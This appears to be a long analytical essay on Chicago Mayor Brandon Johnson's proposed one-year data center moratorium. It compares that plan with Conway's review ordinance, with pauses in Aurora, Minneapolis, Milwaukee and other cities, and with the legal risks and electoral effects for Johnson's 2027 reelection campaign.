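A city can write rules for data centers without stopping construction. In Chicago, Johnson's task force is drafting permanent rules while developers can still build under the old ones. A pause would protect against developers who file early to avoid the new rules. Whether Chicago needs a year-long pause depends on how many developers are likely to do this and how long the rules take to write.

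### What the Chicago council has done

The council has passed only one of the three data center measures before it this fall, Maria Hadden's requirement that data centers report their energy and water use. Hadden proposed it in July. The council's environmental committee approved it in early September, according to The Daily Line's *Environment committee advances ordinance to opt data centers into city energy benchmarking* (2026), and the full council passed it on September 23. The measure went from proposal to passage in about two months, with no pause in force.

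According to Sheridan, Hadden said in August, "We started with something really straightforward." Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told WTTW News that the coalition didn't oppose the reporting requirement or Johnson's executive order.

Johnson's moratorium and Conway's ordinance went to the Rules Committee the same day. That committee normally has to release a proposal before the zoning or environmental committee can hold a hearing on it. As of December 6, 2026, there were no reports of a hearing or a vote on either one.

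Conway's warning about "months" of debate has therefore come true for both men's proposals. The deadlines in Johnson's August order, which DLA Piper (2026) lists, apply whether or not the council acts, and the task force's draft is due on March 15. If the council passed the moratorium in January, only about two of its 12 months would cover the drafting, and the rest would cover the council's debate over the draft. A pause might be more useful during that debate, because developers would know what rules were coming and have the most reason to file early.

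Tietz says the city and the industry "could have reached an agreement on these regulations pretty quickly" without a pause. That is hard to believe after two rounds of talks over the POWER Act failed in Springfield.

### Aurora wrote its rules in six months

Aurora, a western suburb and the second-largest city in Illinois, is the closest comparison. Its zoning code had no category for data centers, so city staff approved them as warehouses, without a public hearing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026). Chicago's zoning has a similar gap. Aurora residents complained of "unlivable" noise from backup generators at a CyrusOne data center.

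In September 2025 Aurora's council voted 10–1 for a 180-day pause on new data centers and warehouses and on expansions of existing ones. The Real Deal's *Aurora hits pause on data centers amid noise pollution complaints* reported that the pause exempted projects already on file. Other developers could ask the city to process their applications during the pause if they agreed to follow any later code changes. Carl Franco, the alderman who voted no, thought the council had too little information to justify the pause.

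The council adopted permanent rules on March 24, 2026, a day after the 180 days ran out. (Staff had invoked a 30-day extension in case the council needed longer.) City of Aurora's *City Council Approves Regulations on Data Centers* (2026) and IPM Newsroom's *In data center hubs Aurora and DeKalb, two different approaches* describe the main requirements:

- Each new data center needs a public hearing and the council's approval, and the city mails notices to people living nearby.
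- The developer signs an agreement with the city and submits studies of water, energy and sound. The sound study has to hold up once the equipment is running, or the city withholds the permit to operate.
- Evaporative cooling is forbidden, and water use has a limit of 0.2, a measure normally expressed in liters per kilowatt-hour of computing.
- The site must have either renewable power equal to 25% of its peak demand or batteries that can carry 50% of its peak demand for 15 minutes.
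- Operators report their water use, energy use and noise publicly.

These limits would matter in Chicago. A 50-megawatt data center like the one planned for 300 West Adams Street would use up to 1.2 million kilowatt-hours a day. At 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour, its daily water limit would be 240,000 liters (about 63,000 gallons), roughly a fifth of what WTTW News gives for a typical data center. The developer would almost certainly choose batteries over solar panels, since 12.5 megawatts of panels would need something like 60 acres or more. The batteries would have to supply 25 megawatts for 15 minutes. That would cover a brief grid disturbance but not a long outage, so the diesel generators would probably stay.

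Conway has already drafted a rule for Chicago that is close to the first requirement on the list. A city doesn't need six months to write a rule requiring a council vote on each project. Aurora's limits on noise, water and power took more work, and Conway's ordinance is not reported to contain any such limits.

But Chicago has a head start on writing such limits. Aurora did its research and drafting within a single 180-day pause, while Chicago had finished its research before the task force began its seven months of drafting. Chicago therefore doesn't seem to need a pause twice as long as Aurora's, unless Johnson expects the council to be slow.

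The rules haven't driven the industry out of Aurora. Tracey Vacek, the city's planning and zoning director, told IPM Newsroom that data centers were still coming, and one developer had agreed to install electric vehicle chargers. It is too early to know whether the rules will make nights quieter for neighbors. Mayor John Laesch said some residents had told the council that the rules were too weak and others that they went too far.

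DeKalb, farther west, never paused and requires little of its data centers beyond height limits, landscaping and metered water. The city manager, Bill Nicklas, thinks planners and developers deserve "some level of trust". That may work for DeKalb, where Meta's data center covers 500 acres and the nearest homes are half a mile to a mile away, but in Chicago the nearest homes may be across an alley.

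### What larger cities did

Other large cities have paused for anywhere from three months to more than a year, usually with exemptions.

| City | Length of pause | Main exemption | Council vote | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 180 days | Projects already on file | 10–1 | Detailed rules in March 2026 |
| Minneapolis | Six months | Downtown data centers under 350,000 square feet | 8–5 | A 7–6 vote in November for case-by-case council approval |
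| Indianapolis | Through the end of 2027 | Three approved projects | 23–1 | The pause went to a city commission for approval |
| Milwaukee | One year, or until rules pass | Projects that win their own zoning approval | 13–0 | Staff began work on permanent rules |

In Minneapolis, the sponsors first asked for a year with no exemptions. They settled in May for six months and an exemption for smaller downtown sites, according to Daily Planet DC's *Minneapolis City Council approves six-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026). The exemption still covers fairly large sites. The entire building at 300 West Adams in Chicago has about 240,000 square feet, so a similar rule would have let that project go ahead.

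Minneapolis made the exemption because downtown property values had fallen for five years, shifting taxes onto homeowners, a problem that would be familiar in Chicago. A downtown building with a data center sold for $235 million, more than eight times its assessed value. Council member Elizabeth Shaffer said the higher value meant $2 million in city taxes instead of $250,000.

On November 12, nine days before the pause was due to end, the Minneapolis council passed permanent rules by one vote. New data centers can open only in existing buildings in two downtown zoning districts, and each needs the council's approval. But Mayor Jacob Frey had told council members that he didn't support case-by-case votes, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to require case-by-case approval of new data centers* (2026). Overriding a veto would take nine votes, two more than the rules received.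 The council scheduled a meeting on November 20 for a possible override vote.

Minneapolis used a pause, as Johnson proposes, and ended up with a rule similar to Conway's. The deadline probably helped force a decision, but six months of study didn't produce agreement. If a veto had held, the pause would have expired with the old zoning still in place. That risk is also the main weakness of Johnson's plan.

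Milwaukee combined the two approaches. Alderwoman Marina Dimitrijevic sought a pause after the city's proposed regulations were delayed until October at the earliest. She wanted to stop developers from filing before the rules existed, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Will Pursue Data Center Moratorium*. The ordinance that passed on October 13 generally forbids new data centers and expansions for up to a year, and state law allows a six-month extension. However, as Jannene (2026) explains in *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium*, a developer can still ask for site-specific zoning approval, which involves public hearings and votes by the plan commission and the council.

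Milwaukee's version of Johnson's pause therefore includes a review process like Conway's. Developers lose the right to build without the council's consent, but the council can still approve projects it likes. This is probably the most useful model for Chicago, because it would address Conway's complaint about delay and give developers fewer grounds to sue. Its drawback is that the council would still judge projects before it had standards.

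Milwaukee's experience also supports Johnson's low size limit of 1,000 square feet. An earlier proposal there would have regulated only data centers larger than 20,000 square feet. A developer then proposed a 19,000-square-foot data center at an empty Walmart, but dropped the plan after public opposition. The council applied its pause to data centers of any size.

Indianapolis already had draft regulations on sound, water and electrical capacity when its council voted for a pause in August. Council President Maggie Lewis wanted more time to improve them. Michael-Paul Hart, the one member who voted no, wanted clear development standards instead, which is roughly Conway's position. The pause did not cover three projects that the city had approved despite intense opposition from residents, including a $2 billion DC Blox campus on a former Ford plant site, according to Mirror Indy (2026). The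 city's Metropolitan Development Commission also had to approve the pause. Mayor Joe Hogsett, who appoints five of the commission's nine members, supported the pause.

Seattle had a more urgent reason to act than Chicago has shown so far. Four companies had approached the city's electric utility about five data centers with a combined demand of 369 megawatts. The council unanimously passed an emergency pause on data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes, or very roughly 20 megawatts, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. The threshold spares smaller data centers that serve hospitals, universities and 911 call centers. It is based on electricity, while Johnson's test is based on floor space.

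Two other cities chose shorter pauses. Cleveland paused new standalone data centers for three months, until October 16, with an option for three more, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026). Memphis, where Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has driven a data center boom, rejected a one-year pause on October 20 and passed a shorter one, according to CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* (2026).

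### Cities that skipped the pause

There is less evidence about Conway's approach because few well-documented cities have written strict rules without pausing first. In Collinsville, in southern Illinois, the planning commission recommended a 12-month pause in December 2025, but the city council never enacted one. By March the commission was discussing changes to the zoning text instead, according to *Illinois Moratoria* (2026), an inventory that runs through April. The city had no pending applications, so it risked little by not pausing.

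Sugar Grove, west of Aurora, took more of a risk. Its 2022 zoning rules let developers build data centers by right in certain districts. Village President Sue Stillwell wanted a pause and warned that officials could otherwise lose their say over future projects. The village trustees did not endorse one, The Real Deal (2026) reported in April.

### How common restrictions are, and whether they stop projects

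By August, more than 530 counties and municipalities, including 13 Illinois towns, had blocked or severely restricted data centers, according to a count by the news service Heatmap Pro that Sheridan cited. Kaufmann lists Bloomington, Carbondale, Effingham, Mattoon and West Chicago as Illinois cities that have paused data center development.

Miklian's *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) counted 603 local restrictions in 445 counties through October, 534 of them from 2026. Of the 603, 502 were still active, 46 had been extended, 30 had been replaced, 19 had expired and six had been rescinded. Most are too new to judge, but extension is the most common outcome so far, so developers have some reason to doubt that a one-year pause in Chicago would last only a year.

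Miklian also tested whether early restrictions prevent construction. He compared 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement with 788 other projects. Developers had started building 16% of the 110 and 47% of the others. Much of that gap arose because most of the 110 were announced in 2026 and had less time to start. After Miklian adjusted for the month of announcement and the project's size, the share started was about 8 percentage points lower among the 110, with a plausible range from 17 points lower to 2 points higher. The restrictions may therefore have had no effect on construction.

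One likely reason is that councils often exempt projects already under way. Birmingham, Alabama, for example, paused new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more but let two projects in permitting continue under the old rules, even though residents had organized against both.

The timing of a restriction seems to matter. In counties where Miklian found no organized opposition before the restriction, developers had started one of 39 projects. In counties where residents had already organized, developers had started 17 of 71. Miklian suggests that residents often organize after a developer has filed for a permit, when a pause on new applications comes too late. The two groups of counties may differ in other ways, but the pattern supports acting before applications arrive. It is Johnson's best evidence for a pause in a city with few projects pending, though it also supports passing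 Conway's ordinance early.

### What Illinois law allows

Chicago probably has the power to impose a pause. As a home-rule city, it can regulate for public health, safety and welfare under the Illinois constitution unless state law limits that power. Prairie Rivers Network's *2026 Community Guide to Challenging Data Centers* (2026) advises residents to find out early whether their town has home rule, because it affects what the town can do.

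An Illinois law enacted in 2023 bars counties and municipalities from adopting moratoriums on large wind and solar projects, according to K&L Gates' *Renewables Rule!* (2023), but there appears to be no equivalent for data centers. One bill in the Illinois General Assembly would instead let counties set their own standards for data centers' water use and noise, and would require a public hearing within the 30 days before a county board decides on a site.

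A statewide pause would also have to come from the legislature, since Governor JB Pritzker says he has no authority to impose one. Like Johnson, he can direct his own agencies but needs lawmakers for a ban. In June, Shaw Local (2026) reported that a supporter of stricter local controls had asked the state for a one-year moratorium. For now, each city and county decides for itself.

The US Constitution sets another limit, because it requires governments to pay owners when they take private property. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building pause around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, though it suggested that courts should be more skeptical of pauses longer than a year. Johnson's proposed pause would last one year, so any extension would take it past that point.

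Officials elsewhere in Illinois have been more cautious. Morgan County's state's attorney, Gray Noll, recommended cutting a proposed pause from 12 months to six to make it easier to defend in court, according to *Illinois Moratoria*. Aurora argued that a pause could lower the risk of lawsuits by giving staff time to write sounder rules, according to the city's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations*.

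### Have developers sued?

Data center developers have sued over moratoriums in several states. RCM Hill, a company planning a 1,235-megawatt data center in Hill County, Texas, sued in federal court after the county imposed a moratorium. The company sought $100 million, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026), though RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) puts its investment at nearly $1 million. In early June, the county repealed the moratorium and adopted an approval procedure instead, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026).

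This is what Conway warned about, and the county ended up with something closer to his approach. But Texas gives counties very little power over land use, so Hill County was in a much weaker legal position than Chicago would be.

Other developers have brought similar cases:

- In Chatham County, North Carolina, a company sued over a 12-month pause that blocked a 750-megawatt project. It says it had invested $11 million and already had a legal right to build, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026).
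- In Gibraltar, Michigan, two companies sued over a one-year pause that stopped their application for a 100-megawatt data center, WXYZ reported.
- In Commercial Point, Ohio, a developer asked the state supreme court to make the village vote on its site plan despite an 18-month pause, according to Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court*.
- In Imperial County, California, officials reversed their approval of a data center of nearly a million square feet and froze new ones. A judge has expressed doubt about the county's justification, according to Trellis' *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze*.

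All of these developers had a project in progress when the pause began. A developer with only a vague interest in a city has little to sue over. Chicago could therefore avoid much of the risk of lawsuits by exempting, as Aurora did, projects that have already applied for permits. The exemption would probably help 300 West Adams, whose investors have the most obvious reason to sue, but it would also let through the kind of project that prompted calls for a pause. A short filing cutoff would also matter, because developers could rush to qualify if the council announced the exemption weeks before the pause took effect.

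Conway's ordinance could also be challenged in court. The developer Thor Equities sued Urbana, Ohio, over changes to its zoning code as well as a moratorium, according to WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026). Permanent bans are risky too. A builder is seeking $300 million from Monroe Township, New Jersey, which banned data centers outright, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026). Still, Conway's ordinance would probably be easier to defend in court than a flat one-year halt.

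## Can opposition to data centers win votes for Johnson?

Most Americans oppose new data centers near their homes, and most Chicagoans probably do too. Opposing them could bring Johnson the few extra percentage points he may need to finish in the top two on February 23. It is much less likely to win him the runoff, where he would need votes from many people who disapprove of his work as mayor.

### How much of the campaign is about data centers

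The idea that Johnson is betting on opposition to data centers is journalist Nicole LaFond's interpretation. In her Talking Points Memo briefing, she quoted Johnson's official statement on the moratorium but cited nobody from his campaign to support her headline. Johnson announced the proposal through the mayor's office and gave policy reasons for it.

Johnson's campaign material is mostly about other issues. In mid-October, three weeks after he proposed the moratorium, his campaign's home page didn't mention data centers. It listed $2 billion for schools, parks and libraries, paid leave for 1.4 million employees, and more than 115,000 summer jobs for young people. It grouped his plans for a second term under safe neighborhoods, strong schools, an affordable Chicago and thriving communities.

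*Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson announces reelection bid* (Wojcik, 2026) also doesn't mention data centers in its account of Johnson's launch speech. Johnson told the crowd that billionaires opposed him because he wanted to tax them, recalled the 50 public schools that closed under former mayor Rahm Emanuel, and called himself "the real progressive against the posers". The omission is weaker evidence than the website, because Johnson gave the speech ten days before he proposed the moratorium. But he had signed his executive order a month earlier, so he could have talked about it.

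Opposition to data centers therefore looks like a useful addition to Johnson's campaign rather than the center of it. Still, as the incumbent, he can campaign through his office. The moratorium brought him free news coverage across the country, which matters because he has little money for advertising.

### What polls say about data centers

In a national poll for the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of adult citizens opposed the construction of new data centers in their area, up from 49% in February and March (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). Only 14% were in favor, and 25% took neither side. The research company SSRS surveyed 1,320 people between June 16 and July 19, 2026, mostly online, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

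Of all respondents, 44% were strongly opposed to new data centers and 16% were somewhat opposed. Sixty-nine percent of Democrats were opposed, as were 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents. Chicago votes heavily Democratic, so if its residents think like people with the same politics elsewhere, about two-thirds of them oppose new data centers.

Opinions of AI itself hardly changed between the two surveys. People who used AI often were more optimistic about its effect on the country, but 60% of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. So Johnson can appeal to opponents of data centers without persuading them to dislike AI.

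The age pattern is less helpful to him. Opposition was highest among adults under 30, at 70%, and fell to 57% among those 65 and older, who vote in Chicago's city elections at much higher rates than young adults. Still, most older adults were opposed, so the age gap is more likely to shrink Johnson's advantage than to reverse it.

The question was also easy to say no to. It didn't mention taxes or construction jobs, and it was about building data centers rather than pausing construction while a city writes rules. "In your area" may also mean something different in Chicago than in a small town. The old South Works site is nearly 20 miles from the city's northern edge, where residents may not think of a Southeast Side project as local.

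The coalition behind the POWER Act commissioned a poll in March that found, according to Capitol Fax, that people in Illinois overwhelmingly wanted strict rules for data centers. The coalition wants to pass its bill, so it has an interest in how the questions were worded, but the national figures make the result believable. However, people who want strict rules have as much reason to support Conway's ordinance or the POWER Act as Johnson's moratorium.

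No public poll appears to have asked Chicagoans about data centers. A June 2026 survey of the city by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, didn't ask about them, but it found that 67% of respondents considered the cost of living in Chicago unaffordable. That helps explain why Johnson talks about electricity bills, even though a city moratorium would hardly affect those bills.

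### Will people vote on it?

People can oppose data centers without caring much which candidate agrees with them. The issue helps Johnson only if it changes someone's vote or brings out someone who would otherwise have stayed home.

Crime and the cost of living probably matter more than data centers to most Chicagoans. In an April 2026 poll by Suffolk University and the Chicago Tribune, about one in four respondents named crime as the most important issue, and 59% of that group viewed Johnson unfavorably, according to Hoodline's *Windy City Poll Spells Trouble for Mayor Brandon Johnson* (2026). Several rivals, including Giannoulias, have promised to hire more police officers, so a campaign about crime would be harder for Johnson than one about big technology companies.

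The survey has limits. Suffolk interviewed 500 adults by telephone from April 11 to 15, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. Capitol Fax's *Poll* (2026) pointed out that these were residents rather than registered or likely voters, and that 500 people spread over 50 wards "may have some problems". The interviews also took place four months before Johnson signed his order on data centers. Even so, data centers would have to become a much bigger concern to compete with crime.

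Data centers matter a great deal to people who live near a proposed project, as the August town hall and the November ballot question showed on the Southeast Side. If any Chicagoans choose a mayor mainly over this issue, many of them probably live there.

But these people booed Johnson for declining to oppose the quantum campus, and a rival who promised to fight it could take their votes from him. Johnson may appeal most to people who dislike data centers in general without having a particular project in mind, but they are less likely to vote on the issue.

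PJM's December auction and the January session in Springfield could put data centers back in the news before February, but neither will change household bills before the election. The next scheduled change to the capacity price is in June 2027, two months after the runoff.

### Johnson's approval rating

Johnson began his campaign as one of the least popular big-city mayors in the country. A survey of 1,194 adults between June 15 and 23 put his job approval at 23%, with a margin of error of about four points, according to Isabel Miller (2026), in *Poll*. It had been 25% in December 2025. NORC conducts the polls regularly for the University of Chicago's Mansueto Institute for Urban Innovation, using a panel designed to represent the city's households.

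By October Johnson's approval was 22%, according to CBS News' *Despite Brandon Johnson's low approval ratings, analysts say it's too early* (2026). The new figure probably reflects opinions after his August order, and perhaps after the September proposal. There is no sign that either made him more popular. The margin of error could hide a gain of a point or two, but a jump of five or six points would probably have shown up.

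This doesn't prove that the data center proposal failed to win votes. Someone can disapprove of Johnson and still prefer him to Mendoza because of the proposal. His approval might also have fallen further without it, since he had a difficult autumn in which several SEIU locals stopped supporting him. But people who argue that data centers are reviving his campaign would need evidence that it is recovering.

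The June survey also found that only 13.6% of likely voters wanted Johnson to run again, and 58% weren't excited by the prospect. Far fewer were unexcited by his rivals (14.5% for Giannoulias, 16% for Mendoza and 20% for Quigley), though some respondents didn't know enough about the candidates to have an opinion.

Suffolk found a similar contrast in April. Giannoulias had a 42% favorable and 7% unfavorable rating, and Mendoza had 38% and 11%. For each candidate, about half of residents had no clear opinion, which gives Johnson some room to change how voters see them. Voters already know Johnson, with only 9% saying they had never heard of him, and Capitol Fax found even that number surprisingly high.

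Commentators had doubted Johnson's chances long before he announced. In January, William Galston of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, said Johnson was "in real trouble" in Bloomberg Government's *Chicago Mayor Losing Grip on City as Rivals Build War Chest* (2026). His trouble came from his defeats over taxes and the budget, according to the article.

### Money

According to Wojcik, Johnson has about $600,000 for his campaign and Giannoulias has $22 million, more than 36 times as much. The Johnson figure needs some caution because Wojcik writes for People's World, a left-wing outlet that is sympathetic to Johnson and misdates his launch to Labor Day. But it is consistent with the "shortage of campaign funds" that Lum (2026) mentioned in *'More work to do'* on the day of the launch. WGLT's *Joining the Chicago mayor's race, Giannoulias casts himself as a coalition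 builder* (2026) also gives the $22 million figure for Giannoulias.

Giannoulias raised the $22 million from business leaders and building trade unions, WGLT reported. Michael Sacks, a billionaire investor who was a leading backer of Emanuel, gave $500,000 shortly before Johnson's launch. Johnson can use such donations in his message about billionaires. The union donations make data centers a slightly awkward subject for Giannoulias, since the unions want their members to build them.

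Johnson says he can win without matching this money. "Organized people will prevail over money," he told Walden (2026), in *‘Billionaires vs. Brandon’*, and get-out-the-vote work played a major role in his 2023 victory. An issue can help this sort of campaign by bringing in volunteers, even if it persuades few other voters. The neighborhood environmental groups that welcomed his August order have experienced organizers. Many of these groups are charities, which federal law bars from endorsing candidates, but their members can knock on doors.

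Volunteers who oppose data centers would only partly make up for the SEIU members Johnson has lost. The teachers' union still supports him, and its president, Stacey Davis Gates, attended the launch.

### How few votes it can take to reach the runoff

Johnson reached the 2023 runoff with just over a fifth of the vote, because eight other candidates divided the rest.

| Candidate | First round, February 2023 | Runoff, April 2023 |
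|---|---|---|
| Paul Vallas | 32.9% | 47.8% |
| Brandon Johnson | 21.6% | 52.2% |
| Lori Lightfoot | 16.8% | Eliminated |
| Jesús García | 13.7% | Eliminated |
| Willie Wilson | 9.1% | Eliminated |
| Four others | 5.8% | Eliminated |

About 565,000 people voted in that first round. Johnson received roughly 122,000 votes, 27,000 more than Lightfoot, the sitting mayor, and that margin was enough to eliminate her.

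An even smaller share can be enough to reach the runoff when the field is larger. In 2019, with 14 candidates, Lightfoot came first with 17.5% and Cook County Board President Toni Preckwinkle came second with 16%. The 2027 field could be about as crowded if most of the 16 candidates survive the challenges to their petitions.

The table shows how Johnson's support compares with these results, assuming the same turnout as in February 2023.

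| Measure | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Second place in 2023 | 21.6% | 122,000 |
| Second place in 2019 | 16% | 90,000 |
| Adults who approved of Johnson in October 2026 | 22% | 124,000 |
| Likely voters who wanted Johnson to run again in June 2026 | 13.6% | 77,000 |

If everyone who approves of Johnson voted for him, he would do about as well as in 2023. That is optimistic, because some of them will prefer another candidate and many don't vote. If only the people who wanted him to run again voted for him, he would need 14,000 more votes to reach the 2019 mark and 45,000 more to reach the 2023 mark. He should gain some, because people who wanted a different candidate in June may come back to him in February.

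Opposition to data centers could supply part of that. Suppose two-thirds of voters oppose new data centers, and one in 20 of those would choose a mayor mainly for that reason. That would be about 3% of voters, or 19,000 people. If Johnson won half of them, and none of that half would have voted for him otherwise, he would gain a little over 9,000 votes. The one in 20 is only a guess, but the result seems about right for a secondary issue. A gain of that size could decide a close race for second place but would not rescue a failing campaign.

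Some voters who oppose data centers would support Johnson anyway. The young progressives among them were already part of his 2023 coalition. He would gain most from people who prefer Quigley or another challenger on most issues but are angry about data centers.

Like Johnson, Lightfoot was an unpopular incumbent in a crowded field in 2023 who needed only second place to reach the runoff. She didn't get it, partly because other candidates attracted voters who had supported her four years earlier. Wilson could do some of the same damage to Johnson by competing for Black voters on the South and West Sides.

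### Why the runoff would be harder

In the 2023 runoff, Johnson won about 319,000 votes, nearly 200,000 more than in the first round. Most of those extra votes came from people who had voted for someone else in the first round or hadn't voted in it, and he needed them to see him as the better of two options.

Vallas made that easier because Johnson could remind voters in a Democratic city that Vallas had once described himself as more of a Republican than a Democrat. Giannoulias is a Democrat who holds statewide office and has the support of many unions, and he has already prepared his answer. Wojcik quotes him as saying, "Vallas called himself a Republican at heart. And I do no such thing."

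Johnson would also have to defend his record. In 2023 many voters barely knew him, and polls a few months before the election had him in single digits. His approval is now 22%. If voters think like other adults, then to win a majority he would need votes from more than a quarter of the electorate in addition to everyone who approves of him. Opposition to data centers alone can't plausibly win over that many people.

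Preckwinkle reached the 2019 runoff with a small base and the teachers' union behind her, then won only 26% of the vote. Johnson's supporters tend to be committed, but an electorate that is tired of him could easily give him a similar result.

The task force's draft rules are due about three weeks before the runoff, which could help Johnson. If he is still a candidate, he could show voters specific limits on noise, diesel exhaust and water instead of asking them to support a pause. But the draft could disappoint people who wanted a tougher policy, or arrive late, as the working group's report did.

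Mendoza would be the easiest opponent for Johnson to run against on this issue, because she says the backlash against data centers is overblown. President Trump has made that position harder to defend in Chicago by telling communities to "let Data Reign", as Kaufmann reported. Johnson could tell voters that Mendoza agrees with Trump about data centers, which would be unfair to her broader record but probably effective. The issue may not distinguish Johnson from Giannoulias at all.

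### Where the other rivals stand

The opponents who accuse Johnson of buying time, whom Talking Points Memo didn't name, also say the moratorium doesn't go far enough. Conway makes a similar criticism, but he has written an ordinance that he would pass instead. A candidate who says only that Johnson should do more hasn't yet given voters an alternative.

Giannoulias's position on the moratorium is unclear. He has reasons to avoid the subject, because his allies in the construction unions and some of his business donors would dislike a halt. But he has been willing to disagree with his donors on taxes. WGLT reported that he promised to support a tax on millionaires when he entered the race in August. That promise weakens Johnson's claim to be the only candidate who would take on the rich.

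Conway's ordinance would give Giannoulias an easy way to respond. He could promise to require a public hearing and a council vote before any data center opened, while leaving developers free to build the ones that passed. Residents would get a say, construction unions could keep working, and Johnson would have to explain why that wasn't enough. Much of Johnson's advantage on the issue could then disappear.

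Quigley's position on the pause is also unclear. He has a strong environmental voting record in Congress, so he could oppose data centers without much difficulty. He, Giannoulias and Wilson each filed tens of thousands of signatures on the first day of filing, according to WTTW News' *Giannoulias, Quigley, Wilson — But Not Johnson — Among First to File Signatures* (2026), so all three are competing seriously for the votes Johnson would need in February.

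Cardenas has the most direct experience with data centers. As an alderperson he chaired the council's environmental committee, and he now sits on the county board that valued Microsoft's Northlake data center at less than half of what the assessor wanted. Johnson could attack that decision as a gift to a giant company, but he may have little reason to, because Cardenas is not among the leading candidates.

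For now, Johnson is the major candidate most closely identified with a halt to data center construction, which gives him an advantage with voters who want one. He will lose that advantage if his rivals also support a halt, and they can change their positions much faster than he can get an ordinance through the council.

### Elections where data centers or power bills mattered

Local officials have lost their jobs over data centers. One of the clearest examples from a large local government is Prince William County, Virginia. Ann Wheeler, the chair of the county board, supported plans for a huge complex of data centers next to a Civil War battlefield. Deshundra Jefferson, who opposed it, beat her in the Democratic primary in June 2023 and won the general election that November.

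Electricity prices were important in several elections in November 2025. In Georgia, two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, defeated Republican incumbents on the commission that regulates electricity rates, each with more than 60% of the vote. They had campaigned against rising power bills and argued that data centers should pay for the power plants they need. Democrats had not won a statewide race for state office in Georgia since 2006.

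In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill promised to declare a state of emergency over utility costs and won the governor's race comfortably. New Jersey and Chicago are both served by the grid operator PJM, which means many New Jersey voters were reacting to the same capacity prices. In northern Virginia, the Democrat John McAuliff made data centers a main theme of his campaign for the state House and narrowly beat a Republican incumbent.

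Democrats did well almost everywhere that day, partly because of anger at Trump, so they might have won some of these races without the issue. In Georgia, city elections also helped by bringing Democrats to the polls. The results show that candidates can campaign successfully on power bills and data centers, but not how many votes the issue gained them.

All of these winners were also challenging incumbents or running for open seats. Johnson is the incumbent, and his rivals can remind voters that Chicago's electricity bills rose while he was mayor. He doesn't set the rates, and the evidence that data centers inside the city raised them is weak, but voters who are angry about their bills may blame him anyway.

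### The 2026 midterms

By the summer of 2026, candidates from both parties were attacking data centers. They had spent millions of dollars on ads about data centers, according to *Voters are fed up with data centers* (Javaid, September 2026). Associated Press reporters had described the buildings as a growing liability in midterm races, even as Trump kept defending them (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026, *Trump keeps embracing data centers even as they become toxic*).

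Trump defended data centers to his own supporters at a rally in Vandalia, Ohio, on October 3, and the crowd went quiet (Associated Press, *Trump's Ohio rally gets quiet after he defends data centers*, 2026). This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with the Annenberg finding that most Republicans oppose data centers near them.

The Democrats' win in the November midterms is weak evidence that opposing data centers would help Johnson, because both parties had tried to use the issue. If two opposing candidates each promise to get tough on data centers, voters who care about the issue have no obvious choice, and it is hard to tell from the result how many votes the promise won. The same could happen in Chicago if Giannoulias and Quigley decide to support stricter rules.

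*Data centers emerging as key issue in Illinois governor's race* (Dougherty and Szalinski, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker and his Republican opponent, Darren Bailey, clashed over data center tax incentives and regulation. Pritzker had paused new tax breaks for data centers while continuing to promote the quantum campus, much as Johnson supports a moratorium without opposing the campus. But a governor's race between a Democrat and a Republican is a poor guide to a nonpartisan city election in which most of the main candidates are Democrats.

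The national races also took place largely where developers were building. Republican-leaning states had 75% of the data centers under construction and 80% of those in planning, according to Cleanview Research figures in CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026). People there could see the construction sites or expected to live next to one. In Chicago, developers mostly propose to put servers in existing downtown buildings, where voters might not notice them.

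### A closer comparison: the Cook County assessor

The March 2026 Democratic primary for Cook County assessor may be more relevant to Johnson than any of the national races. Fritz Kaegi, the incumbent, had tried to make Microsoft and other data center owners pay more property tax. About half of the county's voters live in Chicago. Voters could have rewarded Kaegi for taking on one of the world's richest companies, but he lost to Pat Hynes.

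Data centers weren't the main issue in that race. Voters were choosing the official who assesses their homes, and many were angry about their property tax bills. Kaegi could argue that higher assessments for data centers would help lower those bills, but he was the incumbent when they arrived. Johnson could have the same problem with electricity bills.
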